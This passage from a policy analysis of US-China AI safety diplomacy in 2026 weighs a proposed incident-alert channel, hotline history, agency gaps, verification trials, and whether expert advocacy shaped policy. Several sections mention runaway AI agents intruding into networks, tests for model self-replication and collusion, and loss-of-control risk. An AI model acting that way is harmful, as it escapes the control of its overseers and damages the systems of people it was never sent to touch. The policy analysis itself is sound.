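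**Who answers.** The September talks took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and Global Times reported that China would also use it for follow-up work. If the channel is placed there too, an alert about a runaway agent could go to a commerce ministry. Trade officials talk often and have reason to stay in touch, but they would have to find a technical expert before they could judge the message. A crisis between the armed forces would presumably go through the separate military arrangements. The Associated Press noted that the Chinese statement gave few details about those. The two governments would need to decide in advance which channel to use for a cyberattack that might be either an accident or a military operation.

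A useful warning about a runaway agent would identify the flaws the agent exploits, so that the other side could block it. But if software makers have not yet repaired those flaws, a foreign government could also use the warning to break into American computers. Officials could hold back the details until a repair was ready, but the warning might then come too late to help. They could agree on a compromise beforehand, such as sending the agent's network addresses at once and a description of the flaw once a repair exists.

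**What a false or missing warning would do.** Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a ministry's network and consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to send a notice after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one after 20% of attacks. If a notice arrives, the probability of an attack falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

If no notice arrives, the probability rises to about 89%, so silence is more alarming with a trusted channel than without one. If the officials instead expect Washington to lie after 80% of attacks, they learn almost nothing from a notice, which leaves the probability at about 47%.

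Silence can also be innocent, because a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). To make silence less dangerous, both countries would need to make developers report serious incidents within hours. They could also agree to send an early message saying they don't yet know what happened. But if they sent too many trivial warnings, officials might miss an important one.

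One way to find the right level is to practise. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary, bilateral channel limited to technical information about incidents. Its recommendations are provisional and draw on experience with nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and public health. Officials would use the channel regularly outside emergencies, so that they knew each other and noticed when something was broken. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also calls for regular contact before it is urgently needed. Regular messages would also give each side a record by which to judge the other's honesty.

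### The record of the military hotlines

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compared the channel between the two countries to a nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slow diplomacy was. According to an essay in Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had to give their messages to a telegraph runner and then, the ambassador recalled, "could only pray". The 2024 essay proposed a hotline for both civilian and military AI, or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines.

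The lines between the United States and China have a poorer record. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American officials tried for hours to reach Chinese counterparts who would speak to them, although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. The two defence ministries agreed on their own line in 2008, but the Chinese military did not take the American defence secretary's call on it in February 2023, after the United States shot down the balloon. China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

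So the equipment worked, and the Chinese side chose not to use it. An American who calls during a crisis wants to prevent a misunderstanding, but a Chinese official may think that answering would excuse what the Americans have just done. Better technology cannot fix that, but it might help to describe an AI alert as a technical notice that implies no blame and needs no political reply, much as a country can report an outbreak of disease without apologising for it. The recipient could then act on the warning even if its leaders refused to talk.

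Officials may also have less time to respond to an AI incident than they had with the balloon. Malicious software can spread across the world in minutes, while a call between ministers needs interpreters, advisers and permission. Technical teams could alert each other faster, provided their governments had authorised them to do so beforehand. That authorisation depends on how the two governments organise their agencies.

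### Agencies without enough knowledge or power

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that weak institutions, as well as distrust, stop agreements from working. In both countries, the people who understand frontier models have little authority, and the agencies with authority know little about the models. The paper calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

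On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing models, but it cannot license a model or stop a release, and companies give it access voluntarily. Its position is also fragile, since the White House removed a new director in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has more influence and is highly skilled, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with China. Bessent has the president's support, but Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that his small staff will struggle to coordinate everyone else.

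A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, though they can refuse. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in AI safety, but none is clearly in charge of judging frontier risks. For example, CAICT can test a model, but the CAC decides whether a company may launch it as a public chatbot.

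Asia Society uses this gap to explain why the Geneva talks of 2024 did not last. Generalist diplomats and security officials ran them, so no technical agency had a stake in continuing when the American administration changed. That is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the other causes, including the poor preparation that Hass describes and the new administration's lack of interest. The hotlines are a reason not to rely on this explanation too heavily. Capable agencies can help when both governments are willing to talk, but both militaries had large, experienced organisations with clear authority, and the Chinese side still cancelled meetings and declined calls.

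The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency with the most experience of testing for weapons risks, faces a further difficulty because it has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society thinks that biological, radiological and nuclear misuse could be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither country wants such weapons to spread. But evaluations in these fields are among the most likely to reveal secrets, according to the Bucknall ratings. Officials could perhaps address misuse while protecting secrets by discussing safeguards instead of tests. The agency and Anthropic have built filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they already share the method with other American developers. However, a rival who knew exactly how a filter worked might find a way around it.

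Asia Society expects a lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years to form, probably with technical teams working under political supervision.

### What would settle the dispute

A joint exercise would be the easiest way to test the channel. Track 2 participants have already rehearsed accidents with AI-enabled weapons, but the people who would handle a real alert need to rehearse too. American and Chinese officials could send each other unannounced practice alerts at night and on holidays, some of them incomplete or wrong, and record how long each took to reach someone with the authority to act. If that took a day, then even with good relations between the two presidents, the channel would be useless against a fast-moving AI agent.

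A trial inspection would test the claim that nobody can verify limits on AI. American and Soviet scientists set a good precedent in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control agreements forward, and they suggest using a shared research cluster to try out verification methods for AI. One team could try to hide an oversized training run there while another tried to find it. If inspectors repeatedly found the run without being able to copy the model, sceptics could no longer say that verification is impossible. Supporters of binding limits would have to wait for better methods if the inspectors kept missing it.

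Comparing test results would be easier still. CAISI and CAICT could run the same tests on the same open-weight model, since neither would have secrets about it to protect, and then explain any differences. A large unexplained gap would suggest that the two governments are not ready to accept each other's reports about closed models.

The first real alert would be the strongest evidence, although outsiders might not hear of it for years. It would be most convincing if it arrived before the other country had discovered the problem, and if the recipient could confirm the details from its own records. An alert during a calm month would not resolve the main doubt about the hotlines, which is whether Beijing would answer during a dispute over Taiwan or a new round of sanctions, when its leaders would want to show their anger by staying silent.

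## Have tracking and advocacy changed policy in Washington?

Experts had been proposing a channel for AI incidents for more than two years when Treasury Secretary Bessent offered one to Beijing in September 2026. Officials can also think of an emergency line by themselves, so the earlier proposals don't show that he got the idea from these experts. Some of them may believe he did, but people who write or pay for proposals have an incentive to see their own work in government announcements.

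### What counts as influence

"Influence" can mean four different things, each harder to prove than the one before.

| Step | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Being read | An official or legislator sees the work | A briefing, an invitation to testify, or the reader's own word |
| Being cited | Somebody refers to it in a paper, a hearing or an official report | The reference itself |
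| Supplying an idea | Officials adopt a proposal that came from the work | The proposal came first, the official version shares unusual wording or details, and an insider confirms the source |
| Changing a decision | The government does something it would not otherwise have done | All of these, plus good reason to think that it would have acted differently without the work |

Trackers of AI safety in China clearly have American readers. In September 2023 the Senate Intelligence Committee called ChinAI's Jeffrey Ding to testify about AI and national security. Guest and Williams knew of few Chinese company leaders who had spoken about AI risk, so they referred readers to five pages of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, which listed more. But a committee can hear a witness without acting on the testimony, so having these readers doesn't show that trackers have changed policy.

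The third step requires a proposal to appear before officials start working on the idea, and they may start a year before they announce anything. Insiders can say where an idea came from, but officials tend to credit their own diplomacy, and Track 2 participants tend to credit their own meetings. An official's silence proves little either way, because Track 2 talks give governments what Edelman, speaking to Brookings, calls "total deniability".

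Some influence is never cited because the same people work inside and outside government and carry ideas between the two. Colin Kahl went from Biden's Pentagon to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Remler led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks before he wrote *Red Lines*.

### The nuclear statement and the Geneva talks of 2024

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork for Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl claimed less at a Brookings event in January 2025, where he called human control an area of agreement that had "come to light" in the dialogue and said the participants were proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the meetings, attributed the progress to the teams' glossary.

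At first, the dates seem to support these claims. The dialogue had reached its shared understanding by April 2024, seven months before the statement. That January, Webster and Hass suggested the same principle as a "tangible early win" in their Brookings roadmap. In February, Sheehan recommended it in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) as a symbolic step requiring no great sacrifice.

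The American government already wanted limits on AI in nuclear command before the proposals of early 2024 called for them. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of AI* says that an American declaration on military AI in early 2023 urged states to keep humans in ultimate control of nuclear weapons. Before Biden met Xi in California that November, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to discuss such limits with China. A Hong Kong newspaper predicted a pledge, but on AI the presidents agreed only to start a dialogue. The Track 2 participants might have raised the idea privately with officials before 2023, but only an insider could confirm that.

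The glossary came out in August 2024, too late to have prompted the negotiations over the statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that those negotiations took more than a year.

Sullivan says the hard part was persuading Beijing, which distrusts American proposals for reducing risk. China also had to disagree openly with Russia, a partner that had opposed similar wording in international bodies. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for official ones, and he does not credit them with the statement.

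New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders are very unlikely to let a computer decide on a nuclear strike. Sullivan answers that objection by saying that nothing is low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. Both could be right, since a promise may be easy to keep and still take a year to obtain. Washington did not need persuading, so if the dialogue made a difference, it was probably by letting Chinese experts discuss the principle before their government had to take a position.

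The claim that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare the official talks in Geneva is weaker. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make it in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, and they describe the talks as focused on military AI. But the official American account, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), gives the subject as "AI Risk and Safety" and lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, but none from the Pentagon.

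Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, gives a simpler explanation in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Biden's officials pushed hard to discuss AI safety, and Beijing at first rebuffed them. It agreed to talk when it saw that the world expected the two powers to lead and that agreeing had little downside. Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over".

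The Geneva meeting also showed few signs of careful preparation. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Unofficial talks may still have made the meeting easier to arrange, but it would be hard to say which ones. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that another series brought American and Chinese experts together at about the same time.

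### The focus on non-state actors in May 2026

During the Beijing summit, Bessent said the two countries would work out best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. Earlier that year, Brookings had published essays on non-state actors by American and Chinese members of its dialogue.

Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, which opens the collection, makes three proposals. The two countries would agree on safety guidelines, so that criminals could not just use models from the country with looser rules. They would share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts. They would also set up emergency hotlines, partly because a group could disguise an attack on one country as coming from the other. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, agreed that such cooperation was achievable if it went in small steps and did not hold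 back development.

Chan addresses the same subject as Bessent but proposes a different remedy. Chan assumes that anyone can already use a frontier model cheaply and wants to limit what the models will do, whereas Bessent spoke of keeping the models away from people who would misuse them.

Concern about terrorists using AI also predates the essays. In February 2024, Axios listed terrorists developing chemical and biological weapons among the White House's main fears about AI. Sullivan's 2025 essay names terrorist organisations as a threat to both the United States and China.

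Bessent had a more direct reason to raise the subject. According to the Los Angeles Times, meetings with the heads of America's largest banks about their vulnerability to hackers had alarmed him. He also led the American preparations for the talks. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, lists three subjects that the two countries planned to discuss: unexpected behaviour by models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Bessent stressed the third, which was closest to the banks' concerns, and after those meetings he probably did not need a think tank to alert him to the threat from criminals.

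The emphasis looks like an American choice. Sheehan observed that the Americans seemed to be the ones pushing for AI talks. He also suggested to ChinaTalk that Chinese officials see the United States as their main foreign threat and worry less than Americans do about foreign terrorists. Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, both rejected this, citing the party's intense fear of hostile forces. Their objection was about how Beijing sees threats in general, so it does not affect Sheehan's observation about the talks.

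MacCarthy and Schonander, who also write for Brookings, cited the Brookings essays a week before the summit as a sign of progress in the unofficial talks. This shows that other advocates used the essays, but not that Bessent or his staff did.

### The incident channel

The incident channel fits the experts' proposals more closely. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) announced a Lawfare essay proposing such a channel, and said the essay built on earlier work on hotlines at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Others later suggested similar arrangements.

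| Date | Source | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Xi and his foreign minister, as the Los Angeles Times describes them | They seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI |
| June 2024 | christian.r | The two countries need an AI incidents hotline |
| Early 2026 | Chan | They should set up formal and informal AI "hotlines" |
| 10 May 2026 | A senior Trump administration official | "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter" |
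| By July 2026 | *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* | They should discuss a dedicated channel for urgent notices |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent | The United States has proposed a "notification mechanism" |
| September 2026 | Godek and Elmgren | They should create a standing body for AI risks and incidents |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments | They will establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents |

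The title of *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* is nearly the phrase that both governments used in September. But its words are ordinary ones for such an arrangement. Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that officials took the idea from the paper. The reader expects the phrase to appear 90% of the time if they did, and 60% of the time if they did not. The match then raises the probability only to

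(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

An unusual detail matching the proposal would be much better evidence of borrowing. If the detail had a 50% chance of appearing in a borrowed text and only a 2% chance otherwise, finding it would raise the probability of borrowing to about 86%. The announced terms contain no such detail. Godek and Elmgren's claim to have supplied the design will be much stronger if the channel's eventual rules include both the industry subgroups and the joint reviews they want.

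The dates also make it less likely that the later proposals influenced the policy. The Trump administration was already considering a channel in May, before the July paper appeared online, and Godek and Elmgren published their proposal in the same month that the officials met.

Two company leaders made similar requests three days after Bessent's offer. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and later adding verification and a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Their speeches came too late to explain the American offer, though their companies may have made the case privately beforehand.

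Incidents gave officials another reason to want a channel. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that calls for common safety standards grew more urgent after the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents.

The experts can most plausibly claim that they kept a detailed version of the idea available in the years when official talks had lapsed. The two governments have so far published too little about the channel's design to show whether anyone used that version.

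### Alarm over Mythos

The main rival explanation for the 2026 talks is alarm over Mythos, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue with China, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". In May 2026 he said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials had openly mocked AI safety, and said the change appeared "directly tied" to Mythos.

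When Trump and Xi met at an earlier summit in South Korea in October 2025, several of the experts' proposals were already public, but official AI talks did not resume. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points out that the subject returned to the public agenda only in May 2026. Mythos is the obvious difference between the two meetings, but they are too few to rule out other causes, such as a calmer relationship or Bessent's interest in the subject. The comparison suggests that neither expert proposals nor a summit had been enough to restart official talks.

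Sullivan and Gewirtz, who had served a Democratic president, were by then watching a rival administration from outside government. But serving officials also told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the discussions. The change may not have spread far beyond these officials. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

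Whether Mythos influenced Beijing is less clear. Sullivan thought Chinese leaders felt more urgency than they had in 2024. Sheehan had heard conflicting accounts from people who deal with Chinese officials. Some said the officials saw Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem, and others said the officials were "pretty shook". Asked on 7 May about possible talks, China's foreign ministry said it had no information. China may have agreed mainly because talks on AI required little of it and helped steady the wider relationship, as in 2024.

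Commentators were also calling for talks that spring. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and Council on Foreign Relations fellow, visited China and then argued in the New York Times for an AI safety agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander list several others, including the columnist Thomas Friedman and the former diplomat David Meale. Some of them wrote before news of possible talks broke in early May, when Bessent and the Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, were already involved.

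Research on Chinese AI gave advocates one of their main arguments, that China was now ready for a serious conversation. Singer cited Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said the results were similar to his own company's. MacCarthy and Schonander relied on Sheehan's reading of China's updated AI guidance. But when Bessent explained why the two countries could hold such talks, he cited the American lead in AI and did not mention Chinese safety work.

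Mythos and advocacy overlap as explanations. Anthropic, which campaigns for safety talks with China and tighter chip controls, briefed the administration on what the model could do. It probably persuaded officials where years of reports had failed because it could point to an existing model. Two industry sources told the Los Angeles Times that people in the industry were advising the administration to seek narrow deals with Beijing, like the nuclear one, instead of one sweeping agreement. The administration did roughly that, though a cautious government would probably have started small anyway.

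Mythos is therefore the best explanation of why Washington returned to the talks when it did. It explains less about their content, because a government alarmed by hacking could have responded only with stronger defences and tighter export controls.

### "China will win" and "China regulates too"

Claims about China also affect the argument over whether the United States should regulate its own AI companies. Opponents of regulation say rules would slow American developers and let China win. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox News in 2025 that the competition with China was "fierce" (Mitchell, 2026, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*). The Republican senator Ted Cruz has argued that any killer robot should be American and not Chinese, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan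 told a Harvard audience that he saw no difference between the two.

The argument does not always succeed. In 2025 Cruz and other supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

In May 2026 this argument conflicted with the alarm over Mythos. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent had advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. Silicon Valley objected, and the White House sent its industry allies a memo assuring them that any reviews would be voluntary. The executive order that followed in June lets developers refuse a review.

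Trump has also cited Beijing's views as a reason to leave AI alone. In his 24 September post, he claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it was and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg notes that hours later Xi stood beside Trump and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump was right that Beijing had rejected a slowdown, but Beijing does regulate AI, including through rules on chatbots and AI companions.

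People who favour American rules cite those facts in response. The Carnegie Endowment introduced Sheehan's commentary on Trump's AI order by saying that Beijing regulated AI, "and then Chinese AI companies took off". This is a good argument against the view that regulation must cripple an industry, but it does not show that the rules helped, or rule out that Chinese companies would have grown faster without them.

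China's rules are also a poor precedent for American rules on severe risks, because most binding Chinese rules concern other matters. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks was nowhere near the American level. He thought Chinese companies had too many compliance duties to add voluntary tests, while American companies had few duties and did more voluntary testing. Opponents of regulation could also cite this comparison to support their case.

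Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the assumption that China would keep going and win if the United States slowed down, calling it "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Some China specialists partly support his view. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing sees several races and concentrates on spreading AI through its economy, while the Americans pursue human-level AI.

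Many Americans in the field find this hard to believe. Sheehan says they wonder whether the focus on applications is a "fake out" for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Remler does not think China has chosen to fall behind, and notes that the heads of its leading laboratories complain about a lack of computing power. Sheehan adds that the laboratories also lack money. Leading listed Chinese companies are valued at about $20 billion, and OpenAI at close to $800 billion. If shortages are holding the Chinese laboratories back, some would use an American pause to catch up, and Graylin's dismissal is too quick.

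People who agree that the United States leads China in AI still disagree about what to do. At Harvard in October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, also thought the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". He wanted Washington to be more aggressive in building common technology with its allies. Sullivan warned against a "race to the bottom" on safety and argued that guardrails could help innovation by reassuring the public, though he did not think China was ready to agree on pacing AI development. A six-month lead can be used to argue for moving faster or for spending a few more weeks on testing.

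Some leaders of AI companies do not use China as a reason to hurry. Lim and Kok quote a September essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown but also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. As Roytburg observes, this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race.

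Contact with Chinese institutions is politically risky. About 150 organisations in 15 countries have joined Anthropic's programme for securing software with Mythos, but none was Chinese when the programme began. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to the latest American models might help China defend itself, but agree with Triolo that the idea is "politically radioactive". On 8 September, 12 days before Bessent's meeting with He Lifeng, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

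Experts who want to be heard in this political climate have adapted their proposals and arguments to it, and that change is at least as visible as their effect on Washington's policy. Most American proposals leave out chips, and their supporters present talks as a way to protect the United States or to learn about its rival, as Chu did in the remarks Chow reported.

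## Have tracking and advocacy changed policy in Beijing?

After the party plenum of July 2024 called for oversight of AI safety, the party issued study materials to explain the decision, co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. According to Ng, the passage on AI stresses preventing harm in advance and refers favourably to the international AI safety summits, the EU's AI legislation and some American safety standards. By the test applied to Washington, this shows that people who write for China's top leaders read and cited foreign ideas on AI safety, but not that those ideas changed a decision.

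### How outside ideas reach officials

Translation is the simplest way that foreign proposals could reach officials in Beijing. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS海外信息专报* (2026), a bulletin of overseas information, summarised 15 Western articles and reports in its issue of 21–22 May, eight of them mainly about AI. One was a RAND paper by Jared Mondschein on how the United States and China might cooperate on AI safety. According to the Chinese summary, Mondschein suggests using experiments or real incidents to convince governments of the risks, starting with narrow agreements, and using access to markets instead of chips to enforce standards. The summary was available to Chinese readers less than three weeks after the paper came out. But the same issue also covered the Pope and French nuclear policy, and outsiders don't know which items officials read.

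Professors often take ideas to China's leaders in person. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas in China. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Foreign scientists occasionally meet senior leaders too. Before WAIC in 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official summary does not name the risks they discussed.

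Chinese work on AI standards also draws on foreign texts. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, wrote a commentary on the first version of TC260's framework. They quoted Hinton and the statement that IDAIS scientists had signed in Venice. The Venice meeting took place the same month TC260 published the framework, so the statement probably helped people interpret the framework but did not shape it. CAICT encouraged the companies that had signed the December 2024 safety pledge to share how they evaluate risk, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks.

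Conference reports can bring scholars and standards officials together before anything is published. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) wrote *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on the risks of superintelligence, for a forum at WAIC 2026. Their expert advisers included Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state-backed standards research body. An adviser may read such a report closely or only lend a name to it.

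### The Shanghai AI Lab–Concordia framework

The framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025 draws partly on an idea from Anthropic, an American company. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed yellow and red lines at WAIC a year earlier, as part of a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as a way to complement and extend existing approaches such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models.

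Under the 2025 framework, developers should consider where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. Shanghai AI Lab then tested 18 models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) places each result in a green, yellow or red zone. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research without human control.

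At WAIC in 2025, Huo Fupeng, the state planning official who confirmed the government's support for the China AI Safety and Development Association, also praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. In March 2026 Zhou became chair of TC260's AI safety working group, where he could try to turn the framework into national standards. According to AI Safety in China, he also suggested at the group's first meeting that countries explore ways to recognise each other's test results. The WAIC action plan had already proposed this.

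There is little trace of the Shanghai laboratory's framework in standards so far. TC260's second framework appeared two months after it, but sorted risks into five levels rather than the laboratory's three zones. SESEC describes a Chinese standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risk, which draws on two international standards and TC260's own framework. The Shanghai framework is not among its stated sources, and the standard concentrates on problems such as discrimination, privacy and deepfakes. Work on the standard may have started before July 2025, so the omission does not rule out influence on later standards.

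Zhou also has to work with many others. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the working group's meeting in May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards. A chair can put frontier risks on the agenda, but ministries, companies and test centres will want standards that suit their own work.

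The framework has had a clearer effect on one company. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted the framework's second version for open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) keep the red and yellow lines but argue that open-weight developers should react to warning signs earlier, because they cannot withdraw a model after release. They do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 three months earlier, so it was already interested in the subject. The document also cites TC260's advice on open-source developers' responsibilities, so the documented influence in this case runs from the standards committee to Concordia AI.

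### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Eight institutions founded the association in February 2025, and announced it at a side event of the AI summit in Paris:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

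The association is centred on Tsinghua, and its address and telephone number are there. Its leading figures include Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit of 2023. Singer and colleagues explain that a group of Chinese experts with foreign connections then wanted a body that could join international talks on frontier risks and still fit Chinese politics. Because it was called China's counterpart to those institutes, foreigners knew whom to contact. Because it was a network, the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. The name used in China, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first.

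The founders copied the foreign institutes' diplomatic role more fully than their technical one. The British and American institutes test models themselves. As of June 2025, the Chinese association did not appear to be set up to do so, although some of its members run tests separately. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID, which had little previous connection to AI safety, may have been included to represent industrial development.

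The association's first major public activity after its launch was a three-hour session at WAIC in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions devoted explicitly to safety. The association released a revised version of Chinese companies' safety pledge there, with five more signatories. Companies now promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in international dialogues. But the new text did not define those risks, and it dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots.

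Singer and colleagues had said beforehand that the conference would be an early test of the association's influence at home, because it would show how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, but he had given a similar message the year before. The association had gained a prominent platform and official recognition, but developers had no new duties.

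Singer and colleagues, who base their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, also cautiously suggest that a speech by Xi may reflect the group's influence. The plenum had called for AI safety oversight seven months before the association existed, so the association cannot have prompted that decision, though its members may have advised on it. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed the association mainly to get a place in global talks.

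### The CICIR essay

On 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, the American studies institute at CICIR published *The Great Changes in the World*, a long essay on relations with the United States. The essay, which covers AI among several subjects, argues that the relationship has entered a "strategic stalemate" and that the two countries need a stable way to coexist. It is more interesting than most because CICIR is linked to the Ministry of State Security, though CICIR does not speak for the ministry.

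Concordia AI's newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the passage on AI. The writers cite the International AI Safety Report to show that general-purpose AI is advancing quickly and that its risks concern every country, and give Mythos as an example. They warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They argue that only China and the United States have the resources and standing to lead other countries towards effective rules.

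The citation shows that CICIR's writers used the International AI Safety Report, but not how it reached them. Chinese institutes had been discussing the report for months. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, by Liu and Yuan (2026) at Fudan University, summarised the new edition in February.

An earlier CICIR essay, from December 2024, discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, and the danger of China falling behind, but did not explicitly cover loss of control. A different part of CICIR wrote it, so the contrast with the later essay may partly reflect who wrote each one rather than a change in views. The earlier writers also expected AI safety to be an important area of work for five years because the plenum had mentioned it, so in that case the experts were following the party.

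The 2026 essay came too late to start the talks, since Bessent and the Chinese vice finance minister were already involved by early May. It may have helped explain to Chinese readers a decision that leaders had largely made.

Experts at CICIR drew different lessons from Mythos. Three weeks after the essay appeared, Li Yan, who directs the CICIR president's office, published *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li called Anthropic's decision to limit access to the model an "exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed technology it controlled itself and a Chinese model of AI governance. Li also favoured multilateral cooperation, but did not propose working with Washington on loss of control. An American model can thus alarm Chinese experts without making them want the cooperation that safety advocates propose.

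### How Beijing came to accept talks in 2023 and 2024

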